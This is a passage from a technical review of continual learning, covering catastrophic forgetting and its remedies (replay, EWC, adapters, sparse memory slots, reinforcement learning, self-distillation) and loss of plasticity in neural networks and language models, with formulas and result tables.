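Their method is a form of replay (mixing old or regenerated examples into new training) that needs no saved data. Before the new training starts, they freeze a copy of the model and let it write random text. During training, they add a second term to the loss:

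total loss = loss on the new data + λ × change in predictions on the old text

The second term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the term's weight. Text generated by the model therefore replaces the missing losses on earlier tasks.

In a simple trial, a model with two million weights learned to add numbers, then reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, it completely lost each skill as it learned the next ones, but replaying examples it had generated itself prevented all the forgetting. In a more realistic trial, Marek and colleagues taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, to a Llama model with one billion weights. They prompted the model with only the marker that begins a document, and it generated text suitable for replay. Replaying this text almost eliminated the fall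 in the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

An older method of this kind worked much less well when Zheng and colleagues tried it on their invented people. Their model kept only 19% accuracy on the old questions, and fewer than a fifth of the examples it generated were properly formed, new and accurate. A model can probably write text typical of what it knows more easily than it can list 100,000 people and their birthdays. Self-generated replay may therefore protect general ability better than individual facts.

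To test the effect of capacity, Marek and colleagues trained two copies of a six-million-weight model, mostly on English, and then taught both more Spanish with replay. The first had seen 20 tokens per weight in its initial training and learned the Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had seen 17,000 tokens per weight and was nearly full, so it had the same problem as the two-weight model with three tasks to fit. Every gain in Spanish made its English worse, whatever value of λ they used.

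A lower learning rate also caused less forgetting but needed proportionally more steps, and replay allowed fast training without the forgetting. Marek and colleagues conclude that forgetting isn't an unavoidable result of learning if the model has room. Their evidence is good but small in scale. Apart from the Llama test, their models mostly had 46 million weights or fewer, and most experiments added just one new task.

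Models in real products may be closer to their capacity than the model trained on 20 tokens per weight. Companies like small models because they are cheap to run, and they train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. These models are attractive to customise for individual users, but they may have the least capacity left for new knowledge.

### Scale and pretraining

If limited capacity is part of the problem, larger models should forget less, and early results fit this prediction. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that widening a network's layers reduced forgetting by a surprisingly large amount. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) reported that large pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch. Resistance grew with model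 size and the amount of pretraining data.

Yun Luo and colleagues then found the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023). Forgetting got worse as models grew from one billion weights to seven billion. They suggested that larger models lost more because they started with higher scores. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) cites one of their results, a fall from 36.18% to 26.06% on social science questions. Those questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and a small model that starts at 27% can't fall far even if it forgets everything.

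That could account for much of the disagreement, but the later studies point to other differences:

- **Room to spare.** Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less when they compared models that were equally good at predicting text. For a model of fixed size, though, more pretraining led to more forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues found that more pretraining data helped, perhaps because their models had room left.
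- **Length of the new training.** *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds that the effect of size depends on how much a network changes its internal features as it learns. It also cites earlier work in which longer training cancelled the benefit of size.
- **What the score measures.** *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a 2024 study in which most of the decline came from a lost ability to follow instructions. Two models could keep the same knowledge and still get very different scores.

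The Korean experiments show that a short training run can make a large model look more resistant to forgetting than it is. The 12-billion-weight model forgot about a sixth as much as the 410-million-weight one, but both had trained on the same 40 million tokens, so the larger model had far less new material per weight. In a separate, longer run, the larger model's forgetting rose by about 70% between 40 million and 160 million tokens. It was still small, but the model's size had delayed at least some of the damage rather than preventing it.

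Robots provide the best recent test of pretraining. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studied Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, large models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Each learned a series of ten tasks in simulation, and so did some small models without pretraining. The results depended on how much of each old task's data the researchers replayed:

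| Old data replayed | Average loss of success, large pretrained models | Average loss of success, small models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 to 3 points | 13 to 25 points |
| 2% | about 10 to 20 points | about 40 to 50 points |
| None (two sets of tasks) | 56 to 76 points | – |

A negative loss means that the old skills improved. The title is true only with replay, because without it these models forgot most of what they had just learned, despite their pretraining. With 20% replay, a copy of Pi0 without pretraining also forgot almost nothing, but it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 86% to 90% for the pretrained versions. At that level of replay, pretraining mainly helped the robots learn. It reduced forgetting more when there was little old data to replay.

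The researchers also retrained Pi0 on an earlier task after it had learned another one. It regained its best performance on the earlier task in 6% to 11% of the training steps it had first needed, while a small model needed 33% to 187%. Some of Pi0's speed could have come from learning the task in between, since the tasks in a series resemble one another. A better comparison would be a copy of Pi0 that had learned the later task but never the earlier one. Still, a tenfold speedup is hard to explain by similarity between tasks, especially since the small model usually got no benefit from that similarity.

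### How much of forgetting is an artefact

Most of the forgetting in these experiments comes from the training method, since changing the method makes it disappear. Training the model on old material, or on its own imitation of that material, reduced forgetting the most. This supports the suspicion that researchers made the problem harder by ruling out saved data. Scale helps less reliably. A bigger model has more capacity, but nothing here suggests that developers can solve the problem by adding weights and then training only on new data.

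People using a model can't benefit from its hidden knowledge until someone recovers it. Zheng and colleagues needed questions about 50,000 of the original people to recover knowledge about the rest, and companies wouldn't want to do this after every update. Their finding is still useful to engineers because it shows that the model retains knowledge worth protecting. A later section compares methods for protecting it.

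Small permanent losses are harder to dismiss because they could add up over many tasks. In the biography experiment, training on one new task made about 4% of the old facts unrecoverable. If each later task made the same share of the remaining facts unrecoverable, 66% would survive ten tasks, 13% would survive fifty and under 2% would survive a hundred. The true rate could be much lower for a large model with spare capacity, or higher for one near capacity, and rehearsal would slow the loss. But an assistant that learns every day would reach a hundred updates in a few months, and the experiments so far cover about ten tasks at most. Running the relearning test after each of several hundred updates to a large model would show whether the losses level off.

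## Methods for updating a trained model without losing old skills

Engineers can try to protect old skills by limiting which weights change, keeping some old examples in the training data, or choosing new training data that disturbs the model less. All three can reduce forgetting, but they differ in their drawbacks and in how many updates they have remained effective for.

### Protecting important weights

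Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed the best-known early method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which appeared in a journal in 2017. After a network has learned task A, EWC estimates how much each weight matters to its answers on A. When the network then trains on task B, EWC adds a penalty for moving those weights:

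loss = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of task A, and λ sets how much A counts compared with B. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance as the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answers with respect to that weight, so it is large if a small change in the weight would greatly alter the answers on A. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back towards its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights.

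Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. When every weight was held equally firmly to its old value, the network remembered the first task fairly well but couldn't learn the second properly. With EWC it did both. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Ordinary training never got the total across all ten games above 1, while EWC let the agent learn several games. The agent also had help from returning to the same games several times, keeping recent experience from each, and having a few weights reserved for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting on altered digits, though it slightly impaired new learning.

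One weakness of EWC is that it treats each weight separately. In the two-weight model that forgot task A while learning task B, both weights started at 1 and mattered equally to A, so EWC would penalize changes to them equally. Training on B would pull w₁ down, the penalty would hold it back, and nothing would move w₂. If the penalty and the loss on B counted equally, the weights would settle at (0.5, 1), and the model would output 1.5 instead of 2 on A and 0.5 instead of 0 on B. Changing λ would only shift error from one task to the other.

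The weights (0, 2) fit both tasks, but to find them EWC would have to account for how raising w₂ makes up for lowering w₁. It leaves out such interactions because, for a network with a billion weights, a table of every pair would have a billion billion entries. Even without such a table, EWC needs extra gradient calculations and stored numbers for each weight, which is awkward when developers spread training over many machines, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*.

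### Replaying stored data

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the set of stored examples would grow with every task. Replay has become popular anyway. In continued pretraining, for example, a developer trains a model on a large new body of text, such as medical papers, and mixes in some of the original training text.

*Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), rates replay as the most direct protection against forgetting. Replay doesn't slow the model in use, but it requires storage and a moderate amount of extra training. Privacy rules may forbid keeping the old data, and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that people who fine-tune a language model may never have had it.

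Replaying a small sample of old examples can be enough to help. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept 2% of each task's examples, or about 20. It tracks how far the weights have moved and treats the distance covered in the first 24 training steps as one "day". It replays old examples after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 such days, much as a student spaces out revision. During replay, a penalty pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task.

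Replaying even a small sample of each old task eventually adds a lot of training. If a model stores 2% of every earlier task and goes through the whole store once during each new task, replay adds 99 units of training to 100 units of new material over 100 tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, it adds 9,990 units to 1,000.

### Adding small adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If a layer's weights form a grid W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

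Freezing the original weights W doesn't prevent forgetting, because the model's answers depend on the sum W + BA, and the learned update BA can disturb old answers. Using a separate adapter for each task prevents forgetting, but it rules out transfer between tasks and requires a way to choose the right adapter for each question. O-LoRA is a compromise that gives each task an adapter designed to overlap as little as possible with the earlier ones.

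Feng and colleagues compared these methods on a series of 15 language tasks, using adapters on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. They reported final accuracy and backward transfer, and the middle column here is calculated from those two figures.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy at the end | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 52% | 36.0% | −17.5 |
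| EWC | 58% | 44.8% | −13.8 |
| O-LoRA | 66% | 54.1% | −12.4 |
| Simple replay | 76% | 65.1% | −11.4 |
| FOREVER | 74% | 69.4% | −5.0 |
| Training on all tasks together | – | 77.8% | – |

Simple replay finished 11 points ahead of O-LoRA although it forgot almost as much. Most of its advantage came from learning each task better initially. Old examples may have helped with the new tasks, or they may have kept the model in a state where it could still learn. These scores are consistent with either explanation. FOREVER also limited forgetting on larger models. With an eight-billion-weight Llama model and a different series of 15 tasks, its backward transfer was −2.1.

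### Updating a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a design in which each token uses only a few of the weights in one layer. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of a middle layer with a table of a million memory slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the model makes four lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and averages their values.

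Training every slot that the new text uses still causes catastrophic forgetting, because some slots do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new batch) × ln((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of batches sampled from ordinary training text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches in which the slot was used. A slot used in all 1,000 scores zero, because ln 1 = 0. The multiplier for a slot used in only nine is 4.6. The method trains the highest-scoring slots, as few as 500 per step, and freezes everything else.

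Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with one training step per fact on a batch of paraphrases. They then measured how far its score had fallen on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general knowledge:

| What they trained | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| LoRA adapters | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The model with memory slots also learned more of the new facts. In a second test, on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, all three approaches could learn equally well, but the memory slots again caused much less forgetting. The comparison used the Adam optimiser for the other two approaches and plain gradient descent for the slots, but Lin and colleagues report that the slots still did better when all three used Adam.

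A thousand updates is far more than most continual-learning experiments include, though each update here was tiny. The method also needs a memory table, which most models don't have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added tables to models after pretraining and again found little forgetting. In the same tests, fully fine-tuned models learned little and became much worse at solving school maths problems.

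### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it wrote itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a three-billion-weight language model, which learned maths, science questions or tool use, and a seven-billion-weight robot model, which learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings. Among versions that were equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept their old skills almost intact, while the supervised ones lost a good deal.

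Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from those of the original model. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives an answer y the probability p(y) and the updated model gives it q(y), then

KL = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y))

Suppose a model names objects in pictures, and "sofa" and "couch" are both correct for a particular picture. The original model says "sofa" 90% of the time and "couch" 10%. If training changes this to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If training changes it to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76, nearly 50 times as large, even though the model's answers are always correct in both cases.

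Now suppose the original model says "sofa" 45% of the time, "couch" 5%, and "chair", which is wrong, 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards "sofa" and "couch" equally, so it can remove "chair" and leave the other two in proportion, at 90% and 10%. Supervised training on labels that always say "couch" pushes the model much further, to an answer it hardly ever gave. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that when answers are simply right or wrong, removing the wrong ones and keeping the proportions gives the closest possible model that is always right. (The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction, with the two models swapped.)

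The most thorough test of the idea used a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%, even when each change was scaled by the weight's importance, as in EWC. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. For the small network, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to its existing answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the rewards.

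A later paper, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Training on the student's own answers gave no consistent advantage, and at equal learning rates it usually caused slightly more forgetting. The learning rate mattered much more than whether the student trained on its own answers. The two results can both be right, because even when the student trains on its own answers, distillation moves it toward the teacher's probabilities, which may be far from its own.

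### A model that teaches itself

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but in many jobs all there is to learn from is examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use such examples while still training the model on its own answers:

1. The teacher is the model itself, given a question together with an expert's answer and asked to respond in its own way.
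2. The student is the same model, given only the question. It writes an answer.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the next token.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

This method moves what a model can do with an example in its context into its weights, which is the missing step that the "overhang" essay described. It depends on the teacher performing well without differing too much from the student. On a tool-use task, the original model chose the right action 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with an example. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 after ordinary supervised training.

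The main test involved training a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights on three skills in sequence (science questions, tool use and medical reasoning). The self-taught model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began.

The method worked better on larger models, which make more use of examples. On the science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with three billion weights, but four points better with seven billion and seven points better with 14 billion. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some old ability still disappears, and that the student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text..." when it has been given no text.

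### Failures on harder sequences

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO, a closely related method in which the teacher sees a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempt, avoids catastrophic forgetting. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did find forgetting in *Denser ≠ Better*, where they trained models on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO raised the score on competition maths from 33% to 56%, but by the end of the sequence it had fallen back to 34%. The tool-use score ended at 10%, down from 49% before any training. In a version whose teacher followed the student more quickly, scores collapsed to nearly zero after the third stage. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, learned more slowly but ended above the original model in every category.

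Wang and colleagues attribute this to what each method rewards. GRPO rewards a whole answer, so the model can reach it in whatever way is easiest. SDPO corrects every token, including habits of style unrelated to correctness, and a teacher that copies the student can pass those habits back more strongly. In experiments on maths alone, updating a fast-changing teacher only every ten steps raised the average score on five tests from 65% to 72%.

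Wang and colleagues tested SDPO, not the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, so the latter's three-skill result may still hold, but the methods are similar enough that one sequence of three skills seems weak evidence. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method uses the teacher's answers as the complete target, which favours new learning as much as possible, and proposes a more limited one. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning differ little on a single task, so any advantage must appear over a sequence of tasks.

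Reinforcement learning has trouble too when the tasks are less familiar. Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier tests used material the models had already seen in pretraining. They chose five recent sets of problems with images, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and trained models with two, four and eight billion weights on them in sequence. These are the four-billion-weight results:

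| Method | Average accuracy just after learning | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63% | 40% |
| GRPO | 59% | 48% |
| GSPO, a newer reinforcement learning method | 70% | 56% |
| GSPO with protected weights | 70% | 67% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but they still forgot a lot. Penalising KL divergence on the new task made the models learn less and didn't reliably reduce forgetting. Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far a model's behaviour shifts on the old tasks, and that the shift on the new task is a good guide to this only if the tasks are similar. *RL's Razor* trained models on one new task at a time, so its experiments couldn't have revealed this problem.

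The last row of the table shows their solution, which revives the idea behind EWC but needs fewer resources. After each task, it marks the weights that moved the most and penalizes moving them later. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left final accuracy at 56%, so the choice of weights matters. With a squared penalty, as in EWC, accuracy reached only 57%. A squared penalty is close to zero for tiny movements, and Luo and colleagues think that many of these add up to forgetting.

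### Building new skills on old ones

Most of these tests measure whether old skills survive, but a few also give some idea of whether models use those skills to learn more. Shenfeld and colleagues taught models about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the models' original training ended, then asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year. The self-taught model got 98% right and the supervised one got 80%, so the self-taught model could apply the new facts beyond the questions it had practised.

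In Luo and colleagues' experiment, protecting weights also raised the average score on 11 general tests from 59.5% before training to 64.3% after all five tasks, while plain GSPO lowered it to 50.9%. They suggest that skills from one task can help with others only if the next update doesn't erase them. The gains were uneven, and accuracy on questions about everyday photographs fell from 68% to 49%.

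In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to make models reuse old skills. For each new problem, their system finds a stored general procedure, such as "isolate the variable, solve, and verify", and adds it to the training prompt. This cut average forgetting from 42 points to 7 in a three-billion-weight Qwen model trained on four branches of maths in sequence. But the model's final average score was 25.1%, slightly below the 26.3% it scored before this training. A Llama model of the same size improved from 8.7% to 22.8%, though plain sequential training also raised its score to 20.3%.

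A more direct test would compare how many examples a model needs for its tenth task with how many it would need if it had skipped the first nine. The existing tests are too short or too simple for that:

| Method | Sequence tested | Old skills at the end | Sign of building on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 15 tasks | Large losses | None |
| Replay | 15 tasks | Small losses with good timing | Better learning of new tasks, for unclear reasons |
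| Adapters | 15 tasks; 1,000 facts | Large losses | None |
| Sparse memory | 1,000 facts; 1,824 passages | Small losses | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 or 5 tasks | Kept in one test, large losses in another | Mixed |
| Reinforcement learning with protected weights | 5 tasks | Small losses | Gains on most general tests |
| Self-distillation | 3 skills; 4 for SDPO | Kept in the first test, mostly lost in the second | Correct answers to indirect questions |

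## Whether networks lose the ability to learn

Ordinary training can fail even when a network only has to keep learning new tasks and doesn't have to remember old ones. A new network starts from small random weights, but a network that has learned a hundred tasks starts the next one from the weights it learned for the hundredth. If those weights are a worse starting point than random ones, the network has lost plasticity.

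### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues made the problem prominent with *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, to create a long series of tasks in which a network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. Each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score.

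In an earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. With smaller training steps, accuracy rose over the first few tasks before it fell, so a short experiment could have missed the problem.

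A second test started with five kinds of pictures and added five more at a time, up to 100, while the network kept training on all the earlier ones. Up to 40 kinds, its earlier learning helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. By 100 kinds, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk by reinforcement learning, and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The ant learned well until the first change and then got worse with each one. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every attempt. Researchers usually stop this experiment at three million steps. Both forgetting and loss of plasticity contributed to the collapse, since the ant lost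 a good way of walking and then couldn't learn to walk again.

### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found three changes in networks that had lost plasticity. One is that some units stop responding. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If training makes the total negative for every example, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so training can no longer change the weights leading into it. In a series of 800 handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, up to 25% of the units stopped responding.

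The weights also grow, which can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss is 50a² + 0.5b², where a and b are the distances of two weights from their best values. The gradient is 100a for the first weight and b for the second. With a step size above 0.02, a overshoots zero by more each time, so the step size has to be smaller. At 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve.

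Finally, the units become more alike. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a layer uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is direction k's share of the total strength. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and most of the layer's units add almost nothing.

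These changes may not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse while leaving all three measures about the same. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested dead units, weight size and rank as possible causes, got largely negative results, and puts more emphasis on the shape of the loss function.

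### Replacing the least useful units

If a network learns best when its weights are small and random, an engineer could keep supplying some. Continual backpropagation, the method Dohare and colleagues proposed, does this for a few units at a time:

1. Take an ordinary training step.
2. Update a utility score for each hidden unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights leading out of it.
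3. Exempt units that are too new to have become useful. In the test that added kinds of picture, a unit had to be over 1,000 steps old before the method could replace it.
4. Add a tiny fraction of the remaining units to a running count. With 512 units and a fraction of one in 100,000, the count passes 1 about every 200 steps.
5. When it does, replace the unit with the lowest utility. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, restart its age and utility at zero, and subtract 1 from the count.

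A unit that outputs 2 through weights of 0.5 and −0.5 scores 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. A unit that outputs 5 through weights of 0.01 and −0.01 scores only 5 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.1. The method would replace the second unit first because, although it is more active, it has little effect on the next layer. The replacement's outgoing weights start at zero, so it can't affect the network's output until training changes them.

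This prevented the decline in both picture tests. On the 5,000th pair of pictures, the network's final accuracy was only slightly better than a new network's, but it reached that accuracy in about ten passes through the data instead of 125. The ant also kept learning when Dohare and colleagues added a mild penalty on large weights to the method, though the results depended on how often the method replaced units. They conclude that loss of plasticity is not intrinsic to deep learning. The method doesn't prevent forgetting. It judges a unit's utility only on recent data, so it may replace a unit that an old task needs.

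### Is the effect an artefact?

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen points out that two common techniques, layer normalisation and weight decay, can greatly reduce this loss of the ability to learn. Layer normalisation is a rescaling step, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. He adds that some researchers attribute the loss to the artificial jumps between tasks.

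The evidence for weight decay is good but uneven. With a similar penalty on large weights, Dohare and colleagues' network kept improving over at least 5,000 pairs of pictures, which weakens their claim that only methods with a random element can preserve plasticity indefinitely. But the penalty only partly helped on the scrambled digits, and for the ant it had to be so strong that the ant never learned to walk really well. Normalisation did worse. A version suited to data arriving one example at a time helped at first, but accuracy later fell below that of plain training.

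Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested the claim about jumps. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for 5,120 pictures of digits, then assigned new random labels for each new task. Even with layer normalisation, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

Liu and Mou then made the same changes gradually, in 50 steps. For a picture labelled "7", the label's probability of 7 fell slightly at each step until all ten digits were equally likely, and then the probability of the new digit gradually rose. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect, with a minor decline after task 35. When they made each change in two steps, accuracy was between the results for sudden and gradual changes. A small language model learning a series of ciphers showed the same pattern. Its test score had fallen to 20% after 50 ciphers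 when the changes were sudden, but stayed high when they gradually replaced old examples with new ones.

Liu and Mou also proved that if the loss changes slowly enough, gradient descent can follow a good solution as it moves. The proof assumes that each change only stretches or turns the loss slightly, so a solution as good as the old one always exists nearby. Real tasks may not have this property.

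Networks can also lose the ability to learn without sudden jumps in the data. When Dohare and colleagues flipped one input bit from time to time, error rose with all six types of unit they tested. That network had only five hidden units, though, and was trained to match one with 100. The ant on a constant floor is another example, although the data changes whenever the ant changes how it walks. Both networks were tiny by current standards, as were Liu and Mou's, the largest of which had about 11 million weights.

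### Language models

J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, one of Dohare's co-authors, later led the most direct test on language models, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). The team trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting word embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

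Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined immediately after the first cycle, while the 83-million-weight model declined only after the seventh. The largest at first improved by over 1.5%, because the other languages helped. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point where decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

P is the number of weights and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks. Doubling the number of weights delays the decline by about 77%. For one billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion weights, it gives about nine trillion tokens.

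These predictions go well beyond the models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested, but they fit an independent result. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that models with one billion weights did worse after fine-tuning if their initial training had used more than two trillion tokens. It found no consistent decline in models with seven billion weights at two trillion tokens.

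These results are hard to dismiss as artefacts, because the models had both layer normalisation and the usual amount of weight decay. The three smallest models still declined when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages together. With mixed languages, the 27-million-weight model became worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at the first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. Sudden changes therefore seem to speed up the decline without being its only cause.

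The search for a mechanism was no more successful than earlier ones. In the 53-million-weight model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, even though its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

The decline is also small. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often hid the decline. *FIRE* (2026) compared training an old language model on new text with resetting all its weights before training it on that text. Longer initial training reduced the old model's advantage, but the reset model still did worse because it had lost everything it knew.

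Developers may also be able to reduce the decline simply by raising weight decay, a standard training setting. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with up to four billion weights and then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. Weight decay is usually set to 0.1, but for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning. For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the best setting was 0.3, even though the model predicted text better before fine-tuning with 0.1. Developers who judge a model only by its performance before fine-tuning may therefore choose a setting that makes it less able to learn later.

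Fine-tuning on a few tasks seems to do little harm to a network's ability to learn. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained language models in sequence on maths problems in Chinese, general questions in French and programming in English, and found that the later tasks were only slightly harder to learn. Three tasks are too few to show whether learning would get much harder over a longer sequence, since Dohare and colleagues' network also did well at first.

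### Narrow outputs are a different problem

A model can also stop improving during reinforcement learning because it keeps giving the same answers. If it gives the right answer one time in ten, at least one of 16 attempts will be right 81% of the time. If it does so one time in a thousand, that falls to less than 2%, so there is rarely anything to reward. Such a model might learn easily if someone showed it the right answer, whereas a model that had lost plasticity would learn slowly even then.

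Evidence on language models often mixes the two. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, gave a four-billion-weight model either two or 32 passes through a set of worked maths problems. The two versions were about equally accurate on their first attempt, at 15.2% and 15.8%. With several attempts, the two-pass version solved 30.5% of the problems, while the 32-pass version solved only 27.0% because its answers varied less. The 32-pass version then gained much less from reinforcement learning.

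Narrow outputs could explain this, but Liu and colleagues also found that the second version's weights changed less during reinforcement learning, even though its gradients were larger. This suggests that it really was harder to train. They restored much of its ability to improve by averaging its weights with the original model's and resetting the units most responsible for its overconfident answers.

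*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model can solve at all. Training on some problems interferes with others, and the model gets most of its practice on problems it could already solve. This is closer to forgetting and narrowing than to loss of plasticity. To test for loss of plasticity, researchers could use written answers to teach the same new subject to copies of a model saved before and after a long run of reinforcement learning. If the later copy learned more slowly, it would have lost plasticity.

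### How serious the limit is

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call loss of plasticity a fundamental property of neural network training. Their experiments support the weaker claim that standard training eventually causes it. They didn't try continual backpropagation or higher weight decay, and the loss would have to persist under both to be a lasting constraint. In small networks, this looks like an engineering problem with several working solutions. The problem is mostly untested in large language models that learn from thousands of varied tasks.

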